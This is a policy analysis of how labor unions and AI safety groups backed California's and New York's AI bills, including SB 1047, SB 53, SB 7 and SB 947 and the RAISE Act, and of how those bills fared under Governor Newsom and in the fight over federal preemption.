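2. **Before release:** It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
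3. **After release:** It had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, file an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies that ran large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's later model bill, which would make developers strictly liable, SB 1047 would have let a developer defend itself by showing that it had taken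 reasonable care. In judging that care, a court could compare the developer's safety protocol with its competitors', so having a weaker protocol than theirs would have been a legal risk.

The whistleblower clause was broader than the rest of the bill. It would have protected developers' employees who went to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the other rules and nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection. Developers would also have had to let staff raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to send them monthly updates on the investigation.

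### The sponsors and CalCompute

In California, the outside groups that promote a bill are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, the youth group now called Encode, wanted to prevent catastrophes. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for economic justice, was more worried about a few companies controlling the market.

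Its director, Teri Olle, testified at a hearing on April 23, which CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024) transcribes. She pointed out that Meta planned to buy 350,000 specialized chips for AI research, while Stanford's main AI lab had 68. To address this gap, she supported a pricing rule in the bill that would require cloud companies and frontier developers to publish their prices and bar them from discriminating between customers. She also supported the bill's plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster where academics, startups and community groups could work on AI.

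Only CalCompute survived, and in a weaker form. The pricing rule was still in the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described in June, but it was not in the final version. In the spring, the bill required the state's technology department to create the cluster. By August, it only set up a 14-member consortium to plan one, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. CalCompute drew little opposition. The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group that opposed the bill, praised it.

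The sponsor with an economic agenda lost one of its main provisions and most of another. Leicht and Hashim expect the opposite, that safety groups will lose out to partners with broader causes. But the safety provisions changed too. Lawmakers dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have reviewed developers' certifications, and replaced a demand for "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." They also made the first compulsory audits due earlier, in 2026 instead of 2028. Economic Security California Action supported the bill to the end.

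### Which unions supported it, and when

Most of the unions that supported SB 1047 did so late. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that "labor organizations" supported the bill, but they listed only one, the state district council of the Iron Workers. No union spoke on the bill at the April 23 hearing.

The bill advanced without them. Senator Scott Wilk, vice chair of the committee that met that day, had earlier abstained because he thought much of the subject was beyond lawmakers' understanding. At the meeting, he said he would rather err on the side of safety than innovation and promised to vote for the bill. The full Senate passed it 32–1.

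SAG-AFTRA asked its 160,000 members for support on September 10, nearly two weeks after the legislature's final vote. The next day, the union's letter to Newsom appeared in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill*. The article also named the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, as an existing supporter.

The entertainers wrote separately, as individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported more than 125 signatories on September 24. They included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher; its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland; its secretary-treasurer; and 12 members of its national board. Their signatures show that the union's leaders cared about the bill, but the union committed itself through its own letter.

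After the veto, the sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) published a longer list of unions in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The list added the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW), which represents grocery workers, among others, and the California Federation of Labor Unions. It gives no dates, so these two may have joined at any time before the veto.

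| Date in 2024 | Supporter | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2 | Iron Workers' state district council | Official, on the committee's list |
| By September 11 | SEIU | Official, exact date unclear |
| September 10–11 | SAG-AFTRA | Official, public appeal and letter to Newsom |
| September 19 | National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) | Official, but a professional association and not a union |
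| September 24 | More than 125 entertainers | Personal signatures, including union leaders |
| By September 29 | UFCW and California Federation of Labor Unions | On the sponsors' list, exact dates unclear |

### The reasons they gave

In its letter to Newsom, SAG-AFTRA described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union also raised harms AI had already caused performers, including fake pornography and stolen likenesses, and asked policymakers to "protect our members and the public."

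The entertainers thanked Newsom for signing two bills on digital replicas a week earlier, then wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone." They cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of top AI companies warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to get.

The voice actors combined the two kinds of concern. NAVA (2024) and a fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on the transparency of AI training data. Voice actors have an interest in knowing whose recordings a company used to train its AI.

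The sponsors may have organized some of this support. Their campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, offered influencers talking points, draft scripts and feedback on their videos. But a person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge (*Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*) that one of the signatories had written the open letter and that many of the supporters had read the whole bill.

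### The opponents

Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote letters opposing the bill. The investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against it. The mayor of San Francisco and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, also opposed it.

Business groups argued that the federal government should handle this. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, also wanted federal coordination. At the April hearing, Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait for standards from the federal AI Safety Institute. Wiener had anticipated this argument when he presented the bill earlier in the hearing. He said Congress had failed for years to pass laws on social media and data privacy,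 despite bipartisan support.

More specifically, Golombek objected that the early draft used vague terms and would hold developers responsible even when outsiders broke through a model's safeguards. The final bill's "reasonable care" standard partly addressed this, but left courts to decide what care was reasonable.

Others feared the bill would harm open-source AI, in which developers let anyone download and alter their models. The AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, said the bill would burden open-source development and leave startups more dependent on proprietary systems. The Assembly committee's staff answered that the bill required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. But the developer of an open model would still have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people altered cheaply, which could have discouraged a company like Meta from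 releasing its largest models.

The AI Alliance worried about the bill's effect on startups. The Chamber of Progress went further, arguing in the spring that the bill would entrench the biggest developers, which is also Andreessen's cartel argument. Wiener answered that the vast majority of startups would have no new duties.

Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. In a presentation on a California Chamber of Commerce site, Encina Advisors (2024) suggested that companies might move to other states, which already had technology hubs and would be cheaper to move to than another country. But SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it just by moving its head office. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the threat to leave "just theater." Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and, after lawmakers made some, wrote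 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs."

### Testing the explanations

#### Material gain

SB 1047 did not protect performers' jobs. It had no rules on likenesses, consent, pay, layoffs or training data, and its whistleblower protections covered people working for AI developers and their contractors. SAG-AFTRA was therefore not a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, a group that supports a regulation because it profits from it. AI companies don't fit that role well either, though Anthropic got amendments. The union's stated reasons fit only the role of Yandle's Baptists, who support a regulation on moral grounds.

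A developer could have met every duty in SB 1047 while selling software that replaced Hollywood extras. The bill might have helped actors indirectly if it had slowed AI companies down and delayed tools that compete with actors, but Wiener had modeled its duties on what leading developers said they were already doing.

The final text's plans for CalCompute included some gains for labor. They provided for "representatives of impacted workforce labor organizations" on the consortium, and required the consortium to follow labor laws and recommend how CalCompute could give priority to the state's existing public employees. Neither the April nor the June analysis describes any labor representatives, so lawmakers seem to have added them over the summer.

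It is not clear who asked for this. SEIU, which represents many public employees, had the most obvious reason to. But Economic Security California Action cared most about CalCompute, and a legislator could also have thought of it. If a union did ask, it won a voice in planning a project that had no budget. Labor had no reserved seat on the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the regulations on audits and on which models the law covered.

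Anthropic's influence on the bill is better documented than any other outsider's. The Verge reported that lawmakers made a round of amendments directly in response to the company's complaints. On the available evidence, an AI company had more influence over the text than any union did.

#### A side deal

SAG-AFTRA sponsored its own bills that year, AB 2602 and AB 1836. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* reported that the union helped draft its AI bills. AB 2602, one of the union's top priorities, stops employers from relying on certain contract terms to replace a performer's in-person work with a digital replica. It applies when the contract doesn't say how the employer will use the replica and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. According to SAG-AFTRA, AB 1836 requires anyone making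 a replica of a dead performer to get the estate's consent first.

SB 1047 lacked job-protection provisions like these. Newsom signed both bills on September 17 at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles, according to KFI AM 640's *Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Hollywood Actors from AI* (2024).

SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 before Newsom had signed the replica bills. The union took a small risk by doing so, because the fight over SB 1047 was dividing the governor's allies, and a union that cared only about the replica bills would have had good reason to stay out of it.

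The replica bills were already law by the time of the entertainers' letter, and Newsom could not take them back, which made the letter safer to sign. The union's leaders had already got what they wanted for performers and could have stopped there, but they spoke out about SB 1047 anyway, even if Newsom had hoped the replica bills would keep them quiet.

The person in touch with the celebrities told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare so that people would think he had dealt with AI. Others trusted him to do the right thing. There is no evidence that he made the union an offer, and he could have had ordinary reasons to sign two popular bills, one of which, AB 2602, had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 1.

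The separate bills probably made the alliance easier. SAG-AFTRA didn't need SB 1047 to include a clause about replicas, so the safety groups didn't have to give anything up to make room for one. In the bargaining example, the two sides split ten units of a single bill. Here each side had its own bill, so the union could help the safety groups while giving up little that its members wanted.

#### Distrust of AI companies

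Many supporters talked about the companies at least as much as the technology. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing," but supported the bill because he thought the billionaires who run the industry were creating real risks. The director Adam McKay urged Newsom not to give in to Big Tech. Christian Nunes, president of the National Organization for Women, saw SB 1047 as part of a wider effort to hold tech companies accountable.

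SAG-AFTRA had fresh reasons for distrust. It had just been through a 118-day strike in which AI was perhaps the hardest issue to settle. In August 2024, Newsom had arranged a deal that ended proposals, including one the union had backed, to make platforms such as Google and Meta pay for local journalism. Google and the state agreed to contribute money instead, and leaders of several journalists' unions called the result "disastrous."

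Distrust of the AI industry explains why people who doubted the catastrophe scenarios could still support SB 1047. It also explains why they chose that bill, since the industry had resisted it more than any other AI bill on Newsom's desk.

#### Personal ties

Several signatories knew Newsom or had helped him. J.J. Abrams gave $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, and Mark Hamill, Alyssa Milano and Shonda Rhimes had supported him when opponents tried to recall him in 2021. Jane Fonda had campaigned with him against oil drilling. The signatories drew on this history in their letter, reminding him that "We voted for you."

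These ties help explain why the campaign wanted celebrities. Newsom had told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome of bills like this depended on how persuasive the last person on the phone had been, so the campaign had reason to think his friends would matter. The ties explain less about why the celebrities supported the bill, since a friend of the governor could just as easily have stayed out of it.

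#### Sincere concern

The best evidence that SAG-AFTRA's concern was sincere is how unusual SB 1047 was for the union. It was tracking 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright. The Verge found that SB 1047 was the first AI bill the union had backed that had no direct connection to its industry.

Sean Astin, an actor and member of the union's board, also sent Newsom his own letter arguing that only SB 1047 dealt with the largest models and computing clusters. Jason George, another board member, called actors "the canaries in the coal mine." George also compared Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google to warn about the technology, to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

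Concern and distrust are hard to separate because either could have led someone to sign the letter. George expressed both, since he had been on the union's negotiating team during the strike and seen what companies wanted to do with AI. A safety measure that the AI companies also supported would be a more revealing case, because people who mainly distrusted the companies might lose interest in it, while people who feared a catastrophe would still want it.

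Some mixture of distrust and sincere concern fits the record of SAG-AFTRA's support better than material gain or a side deal does. The same can't be assumed of SEIU, UFCW or the ironworkers, because the lists of supporters include their names but not their reasons. SEIU, a service workers' union with members on the state payroll, may have wanted different things from the bill than film actors did.

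### The veto

Newsom had already hinted at his decision. In an onstage interview at a Salesforce conference in September, he said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source AI and said of the industry, "I want to maintain our dominance." He also asked which of AI's risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act without Congress. His objections were to the design of the bill:

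- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to basic functions.
- It lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

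Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill both didn't go far enough and went too far. Both criticisms can be true, because a rule based on size can miss a dangerous small model and still burden a harmless large one. But extending the bill to small models would have covered the startups that its opponents wanted to protect. Starting in 2027, the state could have adjusted the threshold for the number of operations, though the $100 million minimum would have limited the effect of lowering it.

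Newsom's second objection amounts to a preference for regulating how AI is deployed, but he didn't apply it consistently. That same year, he vetoed the Teamsters' driverless truck bill, which would have regulated deployment in an obviously risky setting.

Newsom said he would work on a new approach with experts including Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher (Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024)), who had opposed SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) describes the working group he set up before Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

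### What the defeat reveals about the alliance

SB 1047 passed both houses of the legislature despite the tech industry's opposition, so its veto doesn't show that unions and safety advocates were too weak to beat the industry. The final votes were 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill was six votes short in the Assembly.

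There is little public evidence that unions influenced the votes for SB 1047. SAG-AFTRA sent its letter after the legislature had finished voting, and when the Senate first passed the bill, the ironworkers were the only union on the committee's list of supporters. SEIU or the state labor federation may have lobbied lawmakers over the summer, but the lists of supporters don't show how much lobbying they did.

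SAG-AFTRA therefore aimed its public campaign at Governor Newsom alone, who had his own reasons to protect the state's AI companies. The campaign failed, so celebrity friends and a prominent union were not enough to persuade him. Its failure doesn't show whether they made the decision closer, or whether a campaign that started in April with several large unions would have done better.

SB 1047 also did not test what the partners would do if they had to choose between their priorities. Nobody asked the safety groups to trade audits for layoff notices, or asked SAG-AFTRA to give up its replica bills to save SB 1047. The union was willing to back a catastrophic-risk bill that did nothing for its members' jobs, but it did so at the end of the process, when its own bills had already passed the legislature and supporting another one required relatively little sacrifice.

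## State laws after the veto

In 2025 California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Senator Wiener's second attempt at a law on frontier models, which safety groups had sponsored. He vetoed SB 7, a union-sponsored bill that would have limited how employers use software to manage and fire people. New York then passed its own frontier law, the RAISE Act. In 2026 Newsom signed a revised version of SB 7 and most of the other AI bills that unions had asked him to sign.

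### SB 53

The experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published their report in June 2025. It put most weight on transparency, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the rewritten bill "a very light-touch approach."

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall only on those that also have revenue above $500 million a year. A company of that size has to:

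- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a developer with a weak framework complies as long as it publishes the framework and follows it. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

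Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. They dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. SB 53 therefore does not protect an outside tester who finds something dangerous in a model, although SB 1047 would have.

Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. If that is right, SB 53 required little change from the companies it covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also said the bill ignored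 small developers, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what a small developer can build. The state expected to spend about $2 million a year on enforcement, plus $2.5 million to plan the public computing cluster CalCompute, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

Newsom said SB 53 struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry grow (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)). He also had a personal reason to sign the bill, since it was based on advice he had requested.

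### SB 7

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, was about automated decision systems. These are programs that produce a score, a ranking or a recommendation, such as one that sets a warehouse worker's quota or flags a driver for dismissal. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored it as the "No Robot Bosses Act." The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) describes the version that reached Newsom:

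1. An employer had to tell workers in writing at least 30 days before it first used such a system for decisions about their pay, schedules, tasks, discipline or other conditions.
2. It could not rely solely on the system to discipline or fire someone, or to cut off a gig worker's access to an app. If it relied primarily on the system, a human had to review the output and any other relevant information.
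3. It could not use customer ratings as the only or main input for decisions about workers.
4. Workers could ask for a copy of the last 12 months of their own data behind a decision to discipline or fire them.

The July version went much further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), it let workers appeal a dismissal to someone who had not been involved in the decision, and employers had to reinstate workers who won. It also banned tools that predict workers' behavior or infer their emotions, and it let workers sue. Lawmakers had removed all of these provisions by September.

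One clause made the final version more useful to unions than to other workers. It exempted employers whose union contracts explicitly waived the law and protected workers from management by algorithm, so a unionized company that disliked the law would have had a reason to bargain.

#### What it would have cost

Legislative staff did not estimate the cost to private employers. Their figures for the public sector are mostly illustrative, such as a cost of about $3 million a year if ten state agencies each had to hire two people to comply. The labor commissioner expected to need at least $570,000 a year for enforcement, and more if complaints exceeded a few dozen. The staff expected that they would, since nearly 17 million Californians work for wages or salaries.

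Employers objected more to the paperwork than to the fines, because the civil penalty was a flat $500. The bill covered any system that assists with any employment-related decision, which the California Chamber of Commerce took to include simple scheduling software. The Chamber argued that workers would get too many notices for them to be useful, and that a small business might not know how its software worked. Counties pointed out that they use such systems to schedule police and firefighters.

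SB 53 had eight registered opponents just before the final votes, nearly all of them technology industry associations or general business groups. SB 7 had about 70, including hospitals, grocers, Uber, several counties, wine grape growers and the Western Car Wash Association. Both bills got 45 votes in the Assembly, a day apart, but 17 members voted against SB 7 and only 7 against SB 53.

#### Newsom's reasons

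Newsom gave three reasons for the veto. He said the bill required notices for "even the most innocuous tools." He also considered its restrictions too broad, and said the one on customer ratings would have removed a way to reward good employees. Finally, California's privacy agency was about to issue rules on automated decisions, and he thought the state should first see how well those worked.

Newsom's objection about notices was fair, and it resembles his complaint that SB 1047 applied strict standards to basic functions. His third reason is weaker, because the privacy agency's rules, as he described them, would help workers understand how a system used their data, which is different from requiring a human to review the case before someone loses a job.

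### Who supported the other side's bill

The official list of SB 53's supporters includes three labor organizations: the California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and the state district council of the Iron Workers. Three safety groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute, also supported SB 53, but none of them is on the July or October list of SB 7's supporters. Economic Security California Action isn't either, although it is the SB 53 sponsor with an economic agenda. Apart from the unions, the organizations that supported both bills include TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and inequality, and the California Democratic Party.

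Safety groups missing from a list of supporters did not necessarily oppose the bill. A small group may have had no staff to spare for a bill on workplace software, and one worried about taking up a second cause would have stayed away on principle. Still, the lists show that unions formally supported safety legislation and safety groups did not do the same for labor's. Safety groups may have become more willing since then, as they signed labor's letter to Congress in April 2026.

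Like SB 1047, SB 53 gave labor seats on the consortium that plans CalCompute, three out of 14. This was a small gain for the unions, and it seems unlikely to have been the main reason the whole state federation supported a law on catastrophic risk.

SAG-AFTRA, the most prominent union behind SB 1047, is not on SB 53's list of supporters. Its absence is consistent with the idea that distrust of AI companies drew it to the earlier bill, since SB 53 had an AI company's support and was much less contested. But SB 53 may also have needed less help from actors because it looked likely to pass. The union may also have been busy with other things, since it isn't on SB 7's list either.

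### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it made the largest developers write and publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its penalties were much higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the RAISE Act. New York governors can negotiate chapter amendments, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill and the legislature agrees to change it afterward (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Hochul proposed amendments that replaced the whole text. City & State (2025) reported that she treated this as her best offer, legislators could not accept it, and the two sides seemed stuck for a time.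 Legislative leaders then got some of the bill's strength restored, and Hochul signed it on December 19.

New York's agreed text is close to California's law. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) notes that a company reporting an incident can limit its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what third parties did.

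The bill's sponsors celebrated a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) was also pleased, because companies would face similar rules in New York and California. New York's bill was cut back to follow California's law, which lawmakers had already weakened under pressure from industry.

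It is unclear where New York's unions stood on the RAISE Act, and accounts of the negotiations don't suggest that they took part. S 7599, which Hochul signed at about the same time, was much closer to their usual demands. It requires public bodies, from police departments to school districts, to disclose how they use AI (Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025)). It is also meant to prevent layoffs when these bodies adopt AI, according to the *2025 End of Session Report*. Bloomberg Government saw that month's signings as typical of Hochul, who has long tried to keep both labor and industry reasonably satisfied.

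Nationally, labor was focusing on the same kind of rules. In July 2025 the AFL-CIO set up a task force to help unions in other states write AI bills modeled on bills in California and Massachusetts. Lorena Gonzalez, who co-chairs it, said AI must not become "our next NAFTA," referring to the 1990s trade agreement that unions blame for the loss of factory jobs (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*). The article's examples were bills on automated firing, driverless vehicles and the title "nurse," and none dealt with frontier models.

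### California's workplace laws of 2026

McNerney reintroduced SB 7 in February 2026 as SB 947, which his staff called a reboot with changes to address the governor's concerns (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney). The bill was one of nine AI bills that labor leaders pressed Newsom to sign, telling him that his decision would affect their support if he ran for president. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that he signed seven and vetoed two, which would have protected health care workers. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) published a longer list of victories, which includes bills from outside the nine.

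SB 947 keeps the central rule of SB 7. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone, and if it relies primarily on one, a human has to corroborate the decision. The bills differ mainly in their notice requirements. SB 7 required employers to give notice before they started using almost any system. Under SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on a system has to explain to employees how it was used, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The association and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill.

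The redraft addressed Newsom's complaint about notices but could not address his advice to wait for the privacy agency's rules. Support in the legislature had not grown noticeably either, with final Senate votes of 28–9 for SB 7 and 29–10 for SB 947 (LegiScan's *CA SB947*).

Some of the other laws are modest. SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the advance notice California already requires for mass layoffs, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). It doesn't prevent layoffs or require severance pay. AB 1331 started in 2025 as a bill to keep employers from monitoring workers in private, off-duty areas and during off-duty hours, but the version that became law bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

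AB 1883 goes further by banning surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson about software that scores her empathy and has trouble with her hoarse voice. The new law might restrict such a tool, depending on how courts define emotion.

A few of the laws reserve work for people outright, as the Teamsters' human-operator bills would have done. SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be human. AB 1609 gives customers the right to reach a human representative within 15 minutes. The Communications Workers of America, which has members in call centers, sponsored it.

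Here are the main bills from the two states. Where safety groups' position is unclear, they may well have taken one.

| Bill | Main provision | Safety groups | Unions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Sponsored | State federation, SEIU and Iron Workers supported | Signed |
| SB 7 (California, 2025) | Notice of automated systems, human review of firing | Not on the support lists | Sponsored | Vetoed |
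| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Encode supported | Unclear | Signed with major changes |
| S 7599 (New York, 2025) | Disclosure of government AI, protection against layoffs | Unclear | Unclear, but fits their demands | Signed |
| SB 947 (California, 2026) | Human review of automated discipline and firing | Unclear | Sponsored | Signed |
| SB 951 (2026) | Layoff notices must give information about AI's role | Unclear | Sponsored | Signed |
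| AB 1331 (2026) | No surveillance in workplace bathrooms | Unclear | Sponsored | Signed |
| AB 1883 (2026) | No surveillance of emotions or neural data | Unclear | Sponsored | Signed |
| AB 1979 (2026) | Licensed professionals make clinical decisions | Unclear | Nurses sponsored | Signed |
| SB 928 (2026) | No replacing state university faculty with AI | Unclear | Faculty union sponsored | Signed |
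| AB 2148 (2026) | Public school staff must be human | Unclear | Teachers sponsored | Signed |
| AB 1609 (2026) | Human customer service within 15 minutes | Unclear | Communications Workers sponsored | Signed |
| Two health care bills (2026) | Protections for health care workers from AI | Unclear | Supported | Vetoed |

On September 30, 2026, the day he signed SB 947, Newsom signed AB 1864, which requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they send out (Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026)). The law addresses one of the safety groups' main fears, an AI-assisted biological attack, by regulating DNA orders, and it places no duties on AI developers.

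### Why some bills passed

In 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7. The difference in the bills' reach explains this at least as well as the idea that safety groups had more influence over him than unions did. SB 53 put its heaviest duties on a handful of rich companies, one of which wanted the law. SB 7 applied to every California employer that used software to make employment decisions, including the state itself, so it gave small businesses with no reason to fight SB 53 a good reason to oppose it.

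A bill that covers few companies can still be vetoed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was also aimed at the largest developers, and the Teamsters' driverless truck bills, which affected only a small industry. Colorado's governor vetoed a similar Teamsters bill in 2025, as Mills Rodrigo noted. The vetoed bills required much more of companies than SB 53, which required developers to provide documents that several of them already published. A driverless truck company would lose most of its business case if it had to employ a driver.

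SB 947, by contrast, covers as many employers as SB 7 did, so breadth alone can't have stopped SB 7. How much a bill requires of each company seems to matter more than how many companies it covers, but this pattern was fitted to the cases after the fact, and another governor could easily depart from it.

Safety groups gave up audits and high penalties, and unions gave up appeals and the right to sue. Each lost these provisions to business opponents in separate negotiations, and neither seems to have lost anything to make room for the other. This is only weak evidence against the fear that labor would crowd catastrophic risk out of the law, because with separate bills the two sides had little to compete over.

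Separate bills also let a governor please one partner and disappoint the other. The unions supported SB 53 and got no visible help with SB 7. Encode's support probably wouldn't have saved SB 7, because employers opposed it, but unions saw no evidence that backing a safety bill brings anything in return.

The unions may have succeeded in 2026 more because of timing than because the bills were redrafted. Newsom was about to leave office, and the month he signed the bills, he went to South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. Unions can offer a presidential candidate thousands of volunteers, which safety groups can't. But a Democrat with national ambitions might have wanted those laws even without pressure from labor. On September 29, President Trump announced that technology leaders had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and the next day Newsom attacked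 him for failing to pass comprehensive federal rules (ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). An AFL-CIO spokesperson told Johnson that it was too soon to discuss an endorsement, so if there was a bargain, the unions hadn't yet done their part.

These conclusions rest on about a dozen bills, and one governor decided most of them. The bills differ in subject, cost, year and drafting, so no two are cleanly comparable. All of them also reached a governor's desk. Bills that die in committee leave much less of a record, and a union or a safety group may have its greatest or its least influence at that stage.

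## Federal preemption as a shared opponent

Most of the AI laws that unions and safety groups have won are state laws, and Congress could override them through preemption. Since 2025, opposing preemption has been one of the few things the two groups have done together in Washington.

Unions and AI safety groups can oppose federal preemption together without agreeing about AI. A union can fight it to keep a law like California's SB 947 on automated firing, and a safety group can fight it to keep SB 53, even if neither cares much about the other's law. Preemption would also block state laws that either group hopes to pass later. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so for now both groups are most likely to win something at the state level.

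How well federal preemption unites unions and AI safety groups depends on its wording. A ban on all state AI rules hurts both. A ban on only state rules about AI development mostly hurts safety groups, while a ban on only those about deployment mostly hurts unions. Opponents could therefore try to split the coalition by narrowing the ban.

### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans made the first, very broad attempt at preemption in spring 2025, when they added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The ban would have kept states from enforcing rules on AI or automated decision systems, according to the AFL-CIO's *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*. The Economic Policy Institute explained in a fact sheet that the Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, which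 all 50 states rely on.

Automated decision systems include the workplace software that SB 7 was meant to regulate, so the moratorium covered the laws unions wanted as well as laws on frontier models. In June 2025, it threatened SB 7 and SB 53, which California's legislature was considering, and the RAISE Act, which New York's had just passed.

On June 18, the AFL-CIO and 29 national labor organizations asked senators to remove the ban, according to TTD's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*. In their letter, they called the ban "particularly reckless" and listed it among many reasons to oppose the whole bill (AFL-CIO, 2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

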